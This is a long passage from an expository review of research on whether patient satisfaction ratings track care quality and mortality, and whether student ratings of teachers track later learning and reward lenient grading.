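Researchers adjust for health because healthier people live longer. If satisfied patients really are healthier, an unadjusted comparison makes their outcomes look better and could hide harm from their care. But people's ratings of their own health depend partly on how they tend to answer questions. Some people may rate everything generously, including their health and their doctors. This could explain the reversal, but no study has shown that it does.

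A hypothetical survey covers 3,000 generous raters and 3,000 strict ones, whose doctors all provide the same care. Each group has 1,000 people in good health, 1,000 in fair health and 1,000 in poor health. Generous raters describe their health as one level better than it is and give their doctors top marks. Strict raters describe their health accurately and give their doctors lower marks.

| True health | Chance of dying | What strict raters report | What generous raters report |
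|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1% | Good | Excellent |
| Fair | 2% | Fair | Good |
| Poor | 6% | Poor | Fair |

1. In each group, 10 people in good health, 20 in fair health and 60 in poor health die. That is 90 of 3,000 either way, so a simple comparison correctly shows no link between satisfaction and death.
2. A researcher then adjusts for health by comparing only people who reported the same level.
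3. Among people who reported good health, the strict raters really are in good health, and 1% of them die. The generous raters are in fair health, and 2% die.
4. Among people who reported fair health, 2% of the strict raters die. The generous raters are in poor health, and 6% die.
5. At each level where the researcher can compare the two groups, the satisfied patients are two or three times as likely to die, although satisfaction and medical care had no effect on anyone.

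The real figures fit this account. In the follow-up study, 25.5% of the most satisfied patients called their health excellent, compared with 17.0% of everyone else. People who report better health generally live longer, so the most satisfied patients should have died noticeably less often than others of the same age and background, but they did not. One explanation is that some of the difference came from satisfied patients describing the same health more favorably. Another is that they really were healthier but lost the advantage because of their care. Either explanation would produce the same three odds ratios.

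Adjusting for more facts about health should reduce the distortion, if those facts don't depend on how people answer questions. Jerant and colleagues added such facts in the third stage, and the odds ratio did not fall. However, their count of chronic diseases was also self-reported, and at that stage it no longer predicted who would die. Hospital stays and emergency visits did predict death, but most people have neither in a given year. The 2012 study's analysis excluding the sickest patients has a similar problem. It identified some of them by how they rated their own health, so it would have removed strict raters in poor health while keeping generous raters who were just as ill, which would strengthen a false link between satisfaction and death. A better test would measure health with laboratory results or medical records.

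Generous survey answers could also affect the 2012 spending figures. Before adjustment, the most satisfied patients cost only about 2% more than the least satisfied ($4,729 against $4,646). Adjustment widened the gap to 8.8%, partly because the most satisfied patients reported better health, and people who report such good health would normally cost less. Drug spending is different because the most satisfied already spent about 14% more before adjustment.

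In two studies from Cancer Treatment Centers of America, a hospital chain, satisfied patients died at a lower rate than others, but the ratio between the rates also rose after adjustment for health. *The Relationship between Patient Satisfaction with Service Quality and Survival* (Lis, Patel and Gupta, 2015) followed 778 lung cancer patients. Completely satisfied patients died at 0.75 times the rate of the others. After adjustment for self-reported health, sex, cancer stage and earlier treatment, the ratio was 0.86 and no longer statistically significant. *Self-rated health supersedes patient satisfaction with service quality* (Gupta, Patel and Lis, 2015) followed 917 men with prostate cancer. The ratio rose from 0.46 to 0.76 after a similar adjustment, although only 57 of the men had died. The researchers concluded that health explained most of the apparent benefit, even though they worked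 for the chain, which had an interest in showing that satisfied patients live longer.

In all these studies, satisfaction looked less beneficial or more harmful after adjustments that included self-reported health. The adjustments removed an apparent benefit among the cancer patients and produced an apparent harm in the national sample, where satisfaction initially had no clear link with death. Satisfied patients may be healthier or may only describe themselves that way, but either way the results depend heavily on a single question about health.

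### Evidence that satisfied patients receive better care

Most research has found that better patient experience goes with better care. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle and colleagues, 2013) covers 55 studies of safety and effectiveness. It reports 429 positive associations, in which better experience went with better care or health, and 127 cases of no association. Only one of the 40 individual studies it examined in detail found a negative association, and that study concerned the quality of clinical care rather than deaths. The review therefore seems not to have counted the 2012 mortality study, which appeared 11 months earlier. A 2014 review by Anhang Price and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Xu's reanalysis, also concluded that better experience generally goes with better care.

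Counting associations gives a small one as much weight as a large one, and journals are more likely to publish positive findings. The evidence was strongest on whether patients follow medical advice. In one analysis, patients whose doctors had taken communication training had 1.62 times the odds of following it. For health outcomes that clinicians measured or took from medical records, there were 29 positive associations and 11 null ones.

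The evidence was more mixed on technical quality, which depends most on a doctor's judgment. Some studies found that hospitals with better ratings followed treatment guidelines more closely. Two others compared patients' ratings with assessments of their medical records and found no association. Patients' reports of mistakes also varied in accuracy. Two studies found that the reports matched medical records, but in another, reviewers classified only 2% of the errors patients reported as real medical errors. They attributed most of the rest to misunderstandings or problems with behavior and communication.

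Studies comparing hospitals often link higher satisfaction scores to better outcomes. Trinh, Fortier and Kain (2019), in *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings*, describe research by Boulding and colleagues that linked higher satisfaction to fewer readmissions. Sacks and colleagues found that surgical patients at hospitals with higher satisfaction scores were less likely to die, whether or not they had first suffered a complication. Tsai and colleagues found that major operations cost Medicare $2,698 less per patient at hospitals with higher HCAHPS scores, mainly because patients needed less care after leaving, which is the opposite of the 2012 finding on spending. However, Sequist and colleagues found no significant association between patient experience and clinical outcomes across 373 medical practices.

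Good hospitals may earn high ratings because they have money. In *Payer mix & financial health drive hospital quality* (2015), Manary, Staelin and colleagues argue that hospitals with many uninsured or underinsured patients are paid less for their services, so they have less to invest in quality. A well-funded hospital can afford more nurses, which could improve both its safety and its ratings. Poor results can also cause dissatisfaction. *Patient experience & quality of care* (2023), a research summary from the Australian health service Monash Health, includes a study in which surgical patients who had complications or returned to the hospital within 30 days were less satisfied. In such cases, low ratings correctly reflect bad results, but raising the ratings wouldn't necessarily prevent those results.

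Studies of individual patients can also link higher ratings to lower mortality. *Mortality among patients with acute myocardial infarction* (2010) followed 1,858 American veterans for a year after they left the hospital following a first heart attack. Patients who reported care more attentive to their needs were slightly less likely to die, with a hazard ratio of 0.992 (95% interval 0.986 to 0.999). If that figure is for one point on a 100-point scale, a score 10 points higher would go with a death rate about 8% lower. The researchers adjusted for the patients' clinical condition and for whether they had received the recommended treatments, so gratitude for good technical care is less likely to explain the result.

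Jerant, Fenton and Franks, who worked on the 2012 mortality study, also found a benefit when they asked different questions. Their five yes-or-no questions were about people's usual source of care, such as whether it was easy to reach and attentive to the patient. People with higher scores had lower mortality over up to six years (hazard ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.64 to 0.98). As in their other studies, people with better care may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers could not measure.

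The newest review is more cautious than Doyle's. In *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety*, King, Ainley and colleagues (2026) examined 30 hospital studies published between 2000 and 2023. Seven found that better experience consistently went with greater safety, six found no association, and 17 had mixed results. Of the mixed studies, seven leaned toward an association, five leaned against one, and five had results that depended on the analysis. No study found that worse experience went with greater safety. The reviewers, who work for an institute with its own patient experience questionnaire, rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. None of the studies assigned patients or hospitals at random, and 12 measured safety at least partly by surveying people, mostly staff, about their hospital's safety culture.

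### Why the studies reach different conclusions

Differences between hospitals explain little of the variation in individual patients' ratings but most of the variation in hospital averages. In the earlier estimates for HCAHPS nurse communication, real differences between hospitals account for about 2% of the variation between individual patients' answers. The other 98% comes from differences between patients and between their stays. Averaging 300 patients per hospital cancels out most of that individual variation, so real differences between hospitals account for about 87% of the variation between the averages. Jerant and colleagues note that most studies of primary care also find that ratings depend more on the patient than on the clinician.

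Studies that compare hospitals and studies that compare patients can therefore have opposite results and both be correct. Suppose a hospital with enough nurses probably has happier patients and fewer complications than one without. Suppose also that, at both hospitals, patients who talk a doctor into an unneeded drug are happier than average and have more complications. Comparing the hospitals would show that satisfaction goes with safety, but comparing patients within either hospital could show the reverse. An administrator choosing which hospital to improve would need the comparison of hospitals, while a doctor deciding whether to refuse the drug would need the comparison of patients.

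County averages are even harder to apply to a doctor's decisions. *Association Between Crowdsourced Health Care Facility Ratings and Mortality in US Counties* (Stokes, Pelullo and colleagues, 2021) compared Yelp ratings of 95,120 health care facilities with death rates in 1,301 counties. After adjustment for health behavior, medical care, social conditions and the environment, counties whose facilities averaged one star more had 18 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, or about 2% fewer. Before adjustment, the difference was 41. The reviewers and the people who died were mostly different people, so the result shows little about whether satisfying care benefited any patient. The wording of the reviews is more suggestive, because in five-star reviews "friendly" and "nice" were more common in counties with high mortality, while "helpful" and "question" were more common where mortality was low.

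The choice of question matters too. The 2012 study asked people about every doctor they had seen in a year, so a high score could not be attributed to any particular doctor's conduct. In King and colleagues' review, all six studies that found no association used only overall measures of satisfaction. Of the seven that found consistent associations, two asked specifically about information and communication, while the other five also used overall measures. The difference is slight, but it fits the two-task model's prediction that ratings work best on the parts of care that patients can see.

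Some outcomes depend more than others on care that patients can see. A patient who understands the discharge instructions is less likely to take the wrong medicine and return to the hospital, so readmissions should be lower where patients say staff explained things well. Dependence on an unneeded opioid or a complication from an unnecessary test may take months to appear and bring the patient to a different hospital. A study of readmissions within 30 days would miss much of that harm. A study of deaths over several years would include the fatal cases, but it would also include many deaths that had nothing to do with the patients' doctors.

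The table sets out these differences for the main studies, with the results as ratios for death where the studies provide them.

| Study | Who or what it compared | What people rated | Result for better ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton and colleagues | Adults in a national survey | All clinicians seen in a year | Higher mortality (1.26) |
| Jerant and colleagues | Adults in the same survey over more years | All clinicians seen in a year | No clear link (0.91) before adjusting for self-reported health, higher mortality (1.57) after |
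| Jerant, Fenton and Franks | Individual adults | Features of their usual source of care | Lower mortality (0.79) |
| *Mortality among patients with acute myocardial infarction* | Veterans after a heart attack | One hospital stay | Slightly lower mortality (0.992) |
| Lis and colleagues | Lung cancer patients | Their cancer hospital | Lower mortality (0.75) before adjustment, no clear link (0.86) after |
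| Hospital studies in Trinh and colleagues | Hospitals | Hospital stays | Fewer readmissions and surgical deaths |

None of the studies in the table measured what happens when more depends on the score. By Goodhart's law, ratings that track good care now could become a worse guide to it once doctors' pay depends on them. Evidence that satisfaction tracks quality is therefore a good reason to collect and publish scores, but a weaker reason to tie large bonuses to them. The mortality studies are no stronger as evidence against bonuses, because the researchers did not know how any of the doctors were paid.

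These differences in what the studies compared resolve most of the conflict between the 2012 study and the hospital research. Satisfying care could be dangerous even if good hospitals have satisfied patients. The reversal within the household survey comes instead from adjusting for self-reported health, and nobody has shown whether the harm that appears after this adjustment is real or an artifact of it.

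The heart attack study and the 2012 study still conflict, since both followed individual patients who had rated their care and they found links in opposite directions. The heart attack study may be more trustworthy on this point, because the veterans in it had all had the same serious illness and the researchers adjusted for clinical information about it. But it covered only one year after a single kind of emergency, when patients have little occasion to ask for unnecessary treatment. Its result could be right without ruling out harm to people who ask their family doctor for opioids or scans.

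Hospital comparisons can't rule out that harm either, because it may affect too few patients to change an average. The opioid difference in Jena's study was about one extra patient in 112. Some of those patients could have become dependent on opioids while their hospital's readmission rate and satisfaction score stayed almost the same.

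## Student ratings and later learning under random assignment

In the mortality studies, patients were not assigned to doctors at random, so hidden differences between patients could explain the results. Most research on student ratings has the same weakness, because students usually choose their teachers. If weak students look for teachers known for being easy, those teachers' classes will do badly later however good the teaching was. If only a teacher's best students go on with the subject, the teacher will look better than they are. A military academy in the United States and a private university in Italy avoided both problems by assigning students to teachers at random and then requiring them to take further courses.

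### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) studied 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The registrar's algorithm spread women and recruited athletes evenly across the classes in each required course, but otherwise assigned students at random. To check that the assignment was random, the researchers simulated 10,000 random classes for each real one and found that the real classes differed in ability about as much as chance would predict.

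Everyone who taught introductory calculus followed the same syllabus and gave the same exam. They divided the marking by question, so the same teacher marked every student's answer to a given question. Teachers could not set their own quizzes or assignments, so a generous teacher had no way to raise their own students' scores. All students, including humanities majors, then had to take courses that build on calculus, such as physics, statistics and aeronautics.

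Carrell and West judged calculus teachers by their value added, which is how much better or worse their students did than predicted from information such as college entrance scores and high school records. They measured this first in calculus and then in the later courses, crediting the later results to the original calculus teacher.

One rating question asked how effectively the instructor had helped the student learn. Teachers' ranks on this question correlated at 0.36 with their ranks for value added in calculus and at −0.31 with their ranks for value added in later courses. With correlations of this size, a dean who chose the higher-rated of two calculus teachers would pick the one whose students did better in calculus about 62% of the time, but the one whose students did better in later courses only about 40% of the time. The teacher who ranked last for later courses had the sixth-best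 ratings.

The negative link appeared for all six rating questions that Carrell and West report. It was statistically significant at the 5% level for three of them and only at the 10% level for the others. Because the questions were similar and concerned the same teachers, the six results provide little more evidence than one would.

Lenient marking can't explain these results, because the teachers marked the exam jointly, but teaching narrowly to the exam might. The teachers saw the exam in advance, so they could drill students on what it covered or spend the time on a broader understanding of calculus. Teachers with more than three years' experience had lower value added in calculus than newer colleagues but higher value added in later courses, which would make sense if they taught more broadly. Carrell and West also suggest another explanation, that students who did worse than they expected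 in calculus worked harder afterwards to make up for it.

The differences between teachers were small. A calculus teacher one standard deviation better than average raised students' results by about 5% of a standard deviation, both in calculus and in later courses. In calculus, this was about 0.6% of a student's points. Students of a teacher rated one point higher would do about 2% of a standard deviation worse in later courses, which no student would notice. The ranking matters more to the teachers, whose jobs can depend on it.

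The negative link may also be limited to mathematics. In a 2008 version of the study that covered more subjects, Carrell and West called ratings poor predictors of later achievement, which is weaker than claiming that highly rated teachers do worse.

### One year's students at Bocconi

*Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, which teaches economics, management and law. The study followed the students who entered in 1998, the only year for which the university had both randomly assigned students to a new class for each compulsory course and kept the records. *Do the Best Teachers Get the Best Ratings?* (Kornell and Hausman, 2016), a review of this research, put the sample at about 1,200 students in 230 classes.

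Teachers whose students did better in later courses received worse ratings, while those whose students did better on the teacher's own exam received better ones. Classes in the same course and degree program had the same syllabus and exam questions. Unlike at the Academy, teachers usually marked their own students' papers, although a coordinator checked for large discrepancies. Generous marking could therefore have raised results in a teacher's own course, but other teachers marked most of the later work. Students filled in the ratings before the exam, so they weren't reacting to their mark on it.

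The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In a July 2011 draft, Braga and colleagues estimated that a teacher who was one standard deviation more effective would fall from the median rating to the 31st percentile. They also estimated there that the gap in later results between the best and worst teachers was 23% of a standard deviation, down from 43% in an earlier draft.

Braga's team also tested the idea that students make up for a bad teacher by working harder later. If low marks prompted the extra work, adjusting for students' earlier grades should have changed the estimates of teachers' effectiveness, but they hardly changed. Some students may have attended a different class from the one they were assigned, but leaving out the courses where this seemed most common also made little difference.

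### Why students might mark down an effective teacher

Braga and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which students rate a course by what they gained from it minus the effort it cost them. The gain is the grade, not what they learned. A teacher divides the course between real teaching, which pays off only if students work, and drilling for the exam, which gives everyone the same grade without effort. If μ is the share of real teaching, e is the student's effort and k is the grade from drilling alone, then

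grade = μh(e) + (1 − μ)k

where h(e) is the grade that effort earns under real teaching. The student's satisfaction is the grade minus e²/2η. Here η stands for ability, so the same effort costs an abler student less. Students work until a little more effort would cost them as much as it adds to their grade.

Italian universities grade exams out of 30, with 18 as the pass mark. Suppose that drilling gets everyone a 22 and that under real teaching each unit of effort adds one point to a base of 18. The student then chooses effort equal to η, which lowers their utility by η/2. The table compares a weaker student (η = 4) with a stronger one (η = 12).

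| | Grade | Cost of effort | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either student, drilling only | 22 | 0 | 22 |
| Weaker student, real teaching only | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Abler student, real teaching only | 30 | 6 | 24 |

The weaker student gets the same grade from a teacher who only drills and one who really teaches, but has to work for it with the second, and so rates that teacher lower. The rating doesn't reflect how the work will help in later courses. The stronger student prefers real teaching because it allows a much better grade. If more than half the class resembles the weaker student, the teacher who only drills gets the higher average rating.

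In this model, students know what kind of teacher they have and accurately report how the course went for them. In practice, students may also misjudge how much they have learned, for example after a fluent lecture, which would be a separate reason for the ratings to be misleading.

The model predicts that ratings will follow effectiveness more closely in classes with more able students, and they did. In the 2011 draft, the negative link between teachers' effectiveness and their ratings was about a quarter as strong in classes where more than 27% of students had scored in the top quarter on the entrance test. Even there, the more effective teachers did not get better ratings. Grades also varied more in the classes of effective teachers, as we would expect if real teaching rewards effort and drilling does not.

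To test whether ratings reflect how students feel, the researchers compared them with the weather on the days students filled in the forms. Ratings were lower on cold and rainy days, although the questions covered the whole course and students answered them before that day's lecture. This suggests that mood affects ratings, but it doesn't show that hard work lowers them, because students who give lower ratings in bad weather might not mark down a demanding teacher.

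In the model, each teacher's share of real teaching is fixed. Ratings can harm students even if no teacher changes how they teach, because a university that promotes its highest-rated teachers will keep too many who drill. If teachers can choose how to teach, they also have a reason to drill more, like the expert in the two-task model who is paid for pleasing.

Kornell and Hausman offer a related explanation from the psychology of memory. Some difficulties hurt students' performance during practice but improve their learning, and students tend to think these difficulties are counterproductive. For example, students who practice several types of math problem mixed together make more mistakes during practice than those who practice one type at a time, but do better on a later test. Frequent quizzes and cumulative exams may also lower ratings while improving learning, though Kornell and Hausman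 say their list of such practices rests on intuition.

Setting work of this kind is close to candor, since it gives students what is good for them when many would prefer something easier. It does not always lower the teacher's ratings. Kornell and Hausman describe an introductory biology course whose teachers added daily quizzes and group problem-solving and reorganized the material around the connections between topics. Students found the new version harder, but they did better on the final exam and rated the instructor more highly. Nobody followed those students into later courses, and the comparison was between different semesters, so something else may have changed.

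A later study, *Fear and Loathing in the Classroom* (Insler, McQuoid and colleagues, 2021), casts doubt on drilling as the explanation. It also used random assignment to introductory courses, in a wide range of subjects, with common exams that a committee marked. Instructors who raised their students' scores on the common exam also raised those students' results in the next course. If the instructors had mainly been drilling, their students should have gained little or nothing later.

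Insler's results contradict those from Bocconi more than those from the Academy, where the evidence on this point was weak. Carrell and West report a correlation of −0.68 between teachers' ranks for value added in calculus and in later courses. But their direct estimate of the relationship implies a correlation of only about −0.15, with a margin of error wide enough to include any value. The Academy's results are therefore compatible with Insler's.

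The studies agree more closely on popularity. Insler and colleagues found that instructors whom students liked and considered easy particularly harmed later performance. The paper's keywords include "rate my professor," the name of a public review website, so its measure of popularity may differ from a university's own ratings.

### Ratings and exam results in parallel classes

A much larger body of research measures only how students do by the end of the course. Many universities teach a course in parallel sections, each with its own teacher but all with the same final exam, so researchers can check whether the sections with higher average ratings also have higher average exam scores. Defenders of ratings have long cited *Student Ratings of Instruction and Student Achievement*, a 1981 meta-analysis of 68 such courses. It found an average correlation of 0.43 and concluded that this strongly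 supported ratings as a measure of teaching.

Uttl, White and Wong Gonzalez argue in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (2017) that small studies had inflated the figure. Many of the studies covered ten sections or fewer. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with about 0.2 for 100 sections. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will mostly report very high correlations. One study of five macroeconomics classes reported 0.92, while the largest study, of 190 microeconomics classes, found 0.04.

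Uttl and colleagues collected 97 studies and estimated the correlation in several ways. Some studies adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability, which matters because students were rarely assigned to sections at random.

| Average correlation between ratings and exam results | All 97 studies | 34 studies that adjusted for earlier ability |
|---|---|---|
| Before correcting for small studies | 0.23 | 0.16 |
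| Only studies with at least 30 sections | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| After a statistical correction for small studies | 0.12 | −0.06 |

The last figure has a margin of error from −0.17 to 0.07, so it is indistinguishable from zero. The correction assumes that small studies report higher correlations because of selective publication, not because small courses really differ from large ones. The studies with at least 30 sections also show a very weak link, and that result doesn't depend on this assumption.

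The Academy's correlation of 0.36 between ratings and calculus results is higher than any of these averages, but with about 90 calculus teachers, chance could easily have moved it between 0.2 and 0.5. Random assignment and joint marking may also have revealed a link that cruder comparisons miss. The evidence suggests that students of highly rated teachers do slightly better than other students on exams in those teachers' courses, or about the same. A university that relied on the 1981 figure would trust its ratings far too much.

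### The case for keeping ratings

The best defense of student ratings is that they could improve teaching across a whole faculty even if they rank individual teachers in the wrong order. Kornell and Hausman ask readers to imagine a teacher who grades papers so badly that the better papers get slightly lower grades. Abolishing the grades would be fairer, but students would work much less on their papers, which would get worse. In the same way, teachers who expect to be rated may prepare better, organize their courses more carefully and respond to students more.

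That is plausible, but Kornell and Hausman acknowledge that it needs testing. They would keep the ratings but add assessments by expert teachers and, where possible, measures of what students still know after the course. Braga and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the opinions of the best students, or collecting ratings later, when students have had a chance to use what they learned. Weighting the ratings would require the university to link them to students' records, so they would no longer be fully anonymous. If ratings are collected later, students may have forgotten the course or may use the rating to retaliate for a low grade.

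Because later courses at the Academy were compulsory, its results also can't show whether popular teachers keep more students in a subject. Carrell and West mention research by Hoffmann and Oreopoulos in which teachers' ratings affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more courses in the subject. A student who hated calculus at the Academy still had to take six engineering courses, but at an ordinary university that student might give up mathematics. A teacher who makes the subject enjoyable could therefore do more for later learning than the Academy's results suggest.

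### What two institutions can establish

Random assignment makes it unlikely that differences between students produced the negative link at the Academy or at Bocconi. The findings are therefore good evidence that high ratings can go to teachers who do less for later learning, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens elsewhere. The Academy's students were strong in mathematics, paid no tuition and owed the Air Force five years of service after graduation. The Bocconi students came from a single year in the late 1990s at a selective university.

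Both institutions also used common exams. At most universities, teachers write their own exams, so a teacher who covers more material can test students on it, and teaching broadly need not lower their results. Kornell and Hausman point to one study of courses where teachers did write their own exams. Ratings didn't predict later performance in that study after the researchers adjusted for grades in the first course. But the students had chosen their teachers, which is a source of bias that random assignment was meant to remove.

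Both universities assigned students to teachers at random, but neither randomly varied how much depended on the ratings, so their results can't show whether any teacher made a course easier to get better ratings. Kornell and Hausman propose comparing teachers who are rated with teachers who are not. If such a trial also followed students into compulsory later courses, it could show whether ratings change how teachers teach and whether students learn more or less as a result.

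## Lenient grading and student ratings

A low grade gives students information they may need but would rather not have. At the Air Force Academy and Bocconi, common exams limited how generously teachers could grade. Most university teachers, however, grade the same students who rate them. Students usually submit their ratings before they see their final grade, but they have a good idea of it from earlier test results.

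Courses with higher grades tend to get higher ratings. *Why Good Teaching Evaluations May Reward Bad Teaching* (Stroebe, 2016) cites a summary of earlier reviews in which grades account for about 10% of the variation in ratings. Researchers have proposed three main explanations.

- **Leniency:** Students reward teachers who give higher marks for the same quality of work.
- **Learning:** Good teachers get more out of their students, who earn better grades and rightly give better ratings.
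- **Keener students:** Some classes attract people who would do well and enjoy the subject with almost any teacher.

A teacher who starts grading the same work more strictly should lose ratings only if the leniency explanation is at least partly right.

Comparing students in the same class rules out differences between teachers. Valen Johnson, a biostatistician then at Duke University, reviewed such studies and found that grades and ratings correlated at 0.21 within classes and 0.31 between them. The correlation within classes could still arise because keener students both earn better grades and give higher ratings. But at the University of Washington, Greenwald and Gillmore found that students who expected better grades than their classmates also gave higher ratings to the teacher's handwriting, the audibility of the teacher's voice and the classroom itself. The likelier explanation seems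 to be that a good grade improves a student's opinion of everything about the course, though keen students may also sit nearer the front.

### Separating grades from learning

Weinberg, Fleisher and Hashimoto (2007), in *Evaluating Methods for Evaluating Instruction*, used records of about 45,500 enrollments in 395 sections of three economics courses at Ohio State University. They calculated each section's average grade and, like Carrell and West, measured learning by how well its students did in later courses, in this case economics. They adjusted both figures for the students' test scores and background.

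The table shows how many points higher student ratings were, on a five-point scale, for each extra grade point in the course itself or in later courses.

| Course | Current grades alone | Later grades alone | Current grades, adjusted for later grades | Later grades, adjusted for current grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory microeconomics | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Introductory macroeconomics | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
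| Intermediate microeconomics | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.63 | −0.05 |

Current grades predicted ratings in all three courses. After adjusting for grades, learning had no statistically significant link with ratings in any course. But the margin of error for introductory microeconomics runs from about −0.08 to 0.36, so students in that course may have rewarded learning almost as much as grades. The measure of learning was also noisy, which would weaken its apparent link with ratings. The study is therefore stronger evidence that grades matter than that learning has no effect.

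Students chose their own sections, but the microeconomics results were similar among those who took the course in their first fall, when they presumably knew little about the teachers.

One survey question asked students whether they had learned a great deal from the instructor. The answers predicted later performance no better than answers to other questions. When the researchers presented their work to about 30 undergraduates, the students said they often used the grade they expected to judge how much they had learned. Generous grading could therefore raise ratings by convincing students that the teaching was good, even if they aren't consciously repaying a favor.

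Leniency still explains only a small part of the differences between teachers' ratings. When Weinberg and colleagues adjusted ratings for grades, learning and the type of class, teachers' adjusted ratings correlated with their original ones at 0.94 in introductory microeconomics and 0.82 in the intermediate course. Most of the highly rated teachers would have been rated highly without generous grading.

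### What happens when the grade changes

Johnson surveyed Duke students in 1998 and 1999, before and after they received their final grades. Students who did worse than they had expected lowered their ratings of the professor, according to Duke Chronicle's *Grading on a curve* (2009). The student, teacher and course were the same both times, so neither more motivated students nor better teaching explains the change. Some students may have had a fair reason to do so, though, if the grade showed they had learned less than they thought.

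*A Review of Valen E. Johnson's Book* (McGehee, 2003) explains that a grade's effect on a student's rating of the teacher depends on what grades the student is used to. A B will lower the rating from a student who usually gets As and raise it from one who usually gets Cs. Johnson attributed this to people's tendency to credit themselves for success and blame others for failure. The grade was a quarter to half as important in predicting a student's rating as the opinion of the rest of the class.

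In the 1970s, psychologists also experimented with real students' grades, which Stroebe says no ethics board would allow today. In a 1972 study by Holmes, some students who had earned an A or a B received a grade one step lower. They rated the instructor significantly lower on 5 of 19 questions. In 1979, Vasta and Sarmiento graded one of two large psychology sections more generously, although the two had similar test scores. The generously graded section gave higher ratings on 16 of 18 questions about the course and 24 of 32 about the instructor. These results suggest that lenient grading raises ratings, but Vasta and Sarmiento compared only two sections, which may have differed in other ways, and Holmes didn't test whether his 19 results were significant as a group.

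Holmes's experiment measured the effect of disappointment, which depends on what students expect. If most teachers grade generously, students will come to expect high grades, and a teacher who grades accurately will disappoint more of them.

### Wellesley's cap on average grades

In the fall of 2004, Wellesley College, a women's college near Boston, capped the average grade at 3.33, or B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least 10 students. Teachers could exceed the cap if they explained in writing why a class deserved higher grades. Science and economics departments already graded below the cap, so only the other departments had to change. Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, compared the two groups of departments before and after the cap. This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed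 equally across the college.

Relative to the other departments, average grades in the affected departments fell by 0.17 points, or about a sixth of a letter grade. The share of straight As, which was 29% before the cap, fell by 14 percentage points. Their teachers' average rating fell by 0.11 on a four-point scale, from about 3.4. The share of students who strongly recommended the teacher fell by 5 percentage points, from about 61%, and the share who did not recommend the teacher rose from 5% to just over 7%.

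If lower grades caused the whole decline, grading a full point lower would lower a teacher's rating by about 0.65 points. Almost every student filled in the form, because doing so let them see their grades sooner, so the decline can't be due to angry students being more likely to respond. Keener students probably don't explain the decline either, since the test scores of students who chose the affected courses did not change significantly. But students may have resented the policy as well as their own grades, and some teachers may have changed how they taught. Even so, this is the best evidence that stricter grading lowers ratings.

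The cap had a larger effect on enrollment. The affected departments lost nearly a fifth of the students in their introductory and intermediate courses and more than a quarter of their majors. Enrollment in their advanced courses, which the cap did not cover, hardly changed at first. A department that grades more strictly than others therefore risks losing students even if nobody looks at its ratings.

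Grades fell unevenly, by 0.36 points for Black students and by 0.33 for students with the lowest scores on a quantitative reasoning test. Butcher and colleagues suggest that high grades had been hiding gaps in learning. If so, the college could now direct help where students needed it. They also acknowledge that greater pressure over grades may have hurt some students' work.

### Whether ratings make teachers grade more leniently

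Stroebe, a social psychologist at the University of Groningen, argues that universities' reliance on student ratings is a major cause of grade inflation, a rise in grades without a matching rise in achievement. By 2006, 43% of grades at American colleges were As, up 28 percentage points since 1960. Meanwhile, the time full-time students spent in class and studying fell from 40 hours a week in 1961 to 27 in 2003.

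Stroebe argues that some teachers deliberately lower their standards because they think students prefer easy courses, while others do it by accident. For example, a teacher might respond to complaints by spending longer on a difficult topic, drop another topic to make room, and keep the new version because ratings improve. In *Student Evaluations of Teaching Encourages Poor Teaching and Contributes to Grade Inflation* (2020), Stroebe says that ratings do not measure teaching effectiveness. In his 2016 article, he had allowed that they give some indication of whether a teacher is doing a reasonable job.

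The most informative survey he cites went to all 300 teachers at the University of Wisconsin–La Crosse four years after it introduced ratings, and 63% replied. Because of the ratings, 38% had made their courses easier and 22% covered less material. The ratings also led 40% to state the aims of their courses more clearly and 32% to provide more handouts and other aids, changes that probably helped students.

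In a later survey at California State University, Fullerton, about two-thirds of 208 teachers believed that stricter grading would lower their ratings. Nearly half said they covered less material than they used to. A third survey asked marketing academics how their colleagues tried to influence ratings. Lenient grading was the most common answer, but only 52 people, 9% of the sample, replied.

The La Crosse survey had a far higher response rate than Zgierska's survey of doctors, and it suggests that ratings change what some teachers do. However, the teachers there and at Fullerton described easier or shorter courses, not higher grades for the same work. Making a course easier can also improve it if it was too hard before.

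Ratings can't be the only cause of grade inflation. Grades rose steeply in the 1960s, before most colleges used ratings to evaluate teachers. The Assembly, a North Carolina magazine, links the start of the rise to the Vietnam War, when men with low grades risked being drafted. Students have also improved at some universities. A Duke chemist quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Professors note grade inflation at universities, reasons for trend* (2016) thought better students largely explained Duke's high grades, because Duke had grown from a regional university into a global one.

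Achen and Courant argue in *What Are Grades Made Of* (2009) that teachers lose nothing by grading generously and students like it, so other teachers and departments have to follow to keep their enrollment. Enrollment data from Cornell University support this. After Cornell began publishing each course's median grade, the share of enrollment in courses with a median of A rose from 23.5% to 33.4%.

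Grades have also risen in high schools, where teachers' jobs rarely depend on student ratings. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) reports that average high school grades have risen by 0.48 points since the mid-1980s, compared with 0.35 in colleges. Other pressures must therefore be enough to raise grades substantially. Ratings probably add to those pressures in colleges, but the surveys can't show by how much.

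### How lenient grading affects students later

Denning's team studied high school students in Los Angeles and Maryland. They measured each teacher's leniency by how far grades exceeded what students' standardized test scores and other characteristics predicted. They also measured how readily each teacher passed students who would otherwise have failed.

Students whose math and English teachers were one standard deviation more lenient overall scored about 0.02 standard deviations lower on the next year's tests. They were less likely to finish high school, by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. In Maryland, where the data continued past high school, these students were also less likely to enroll in college and earned less.

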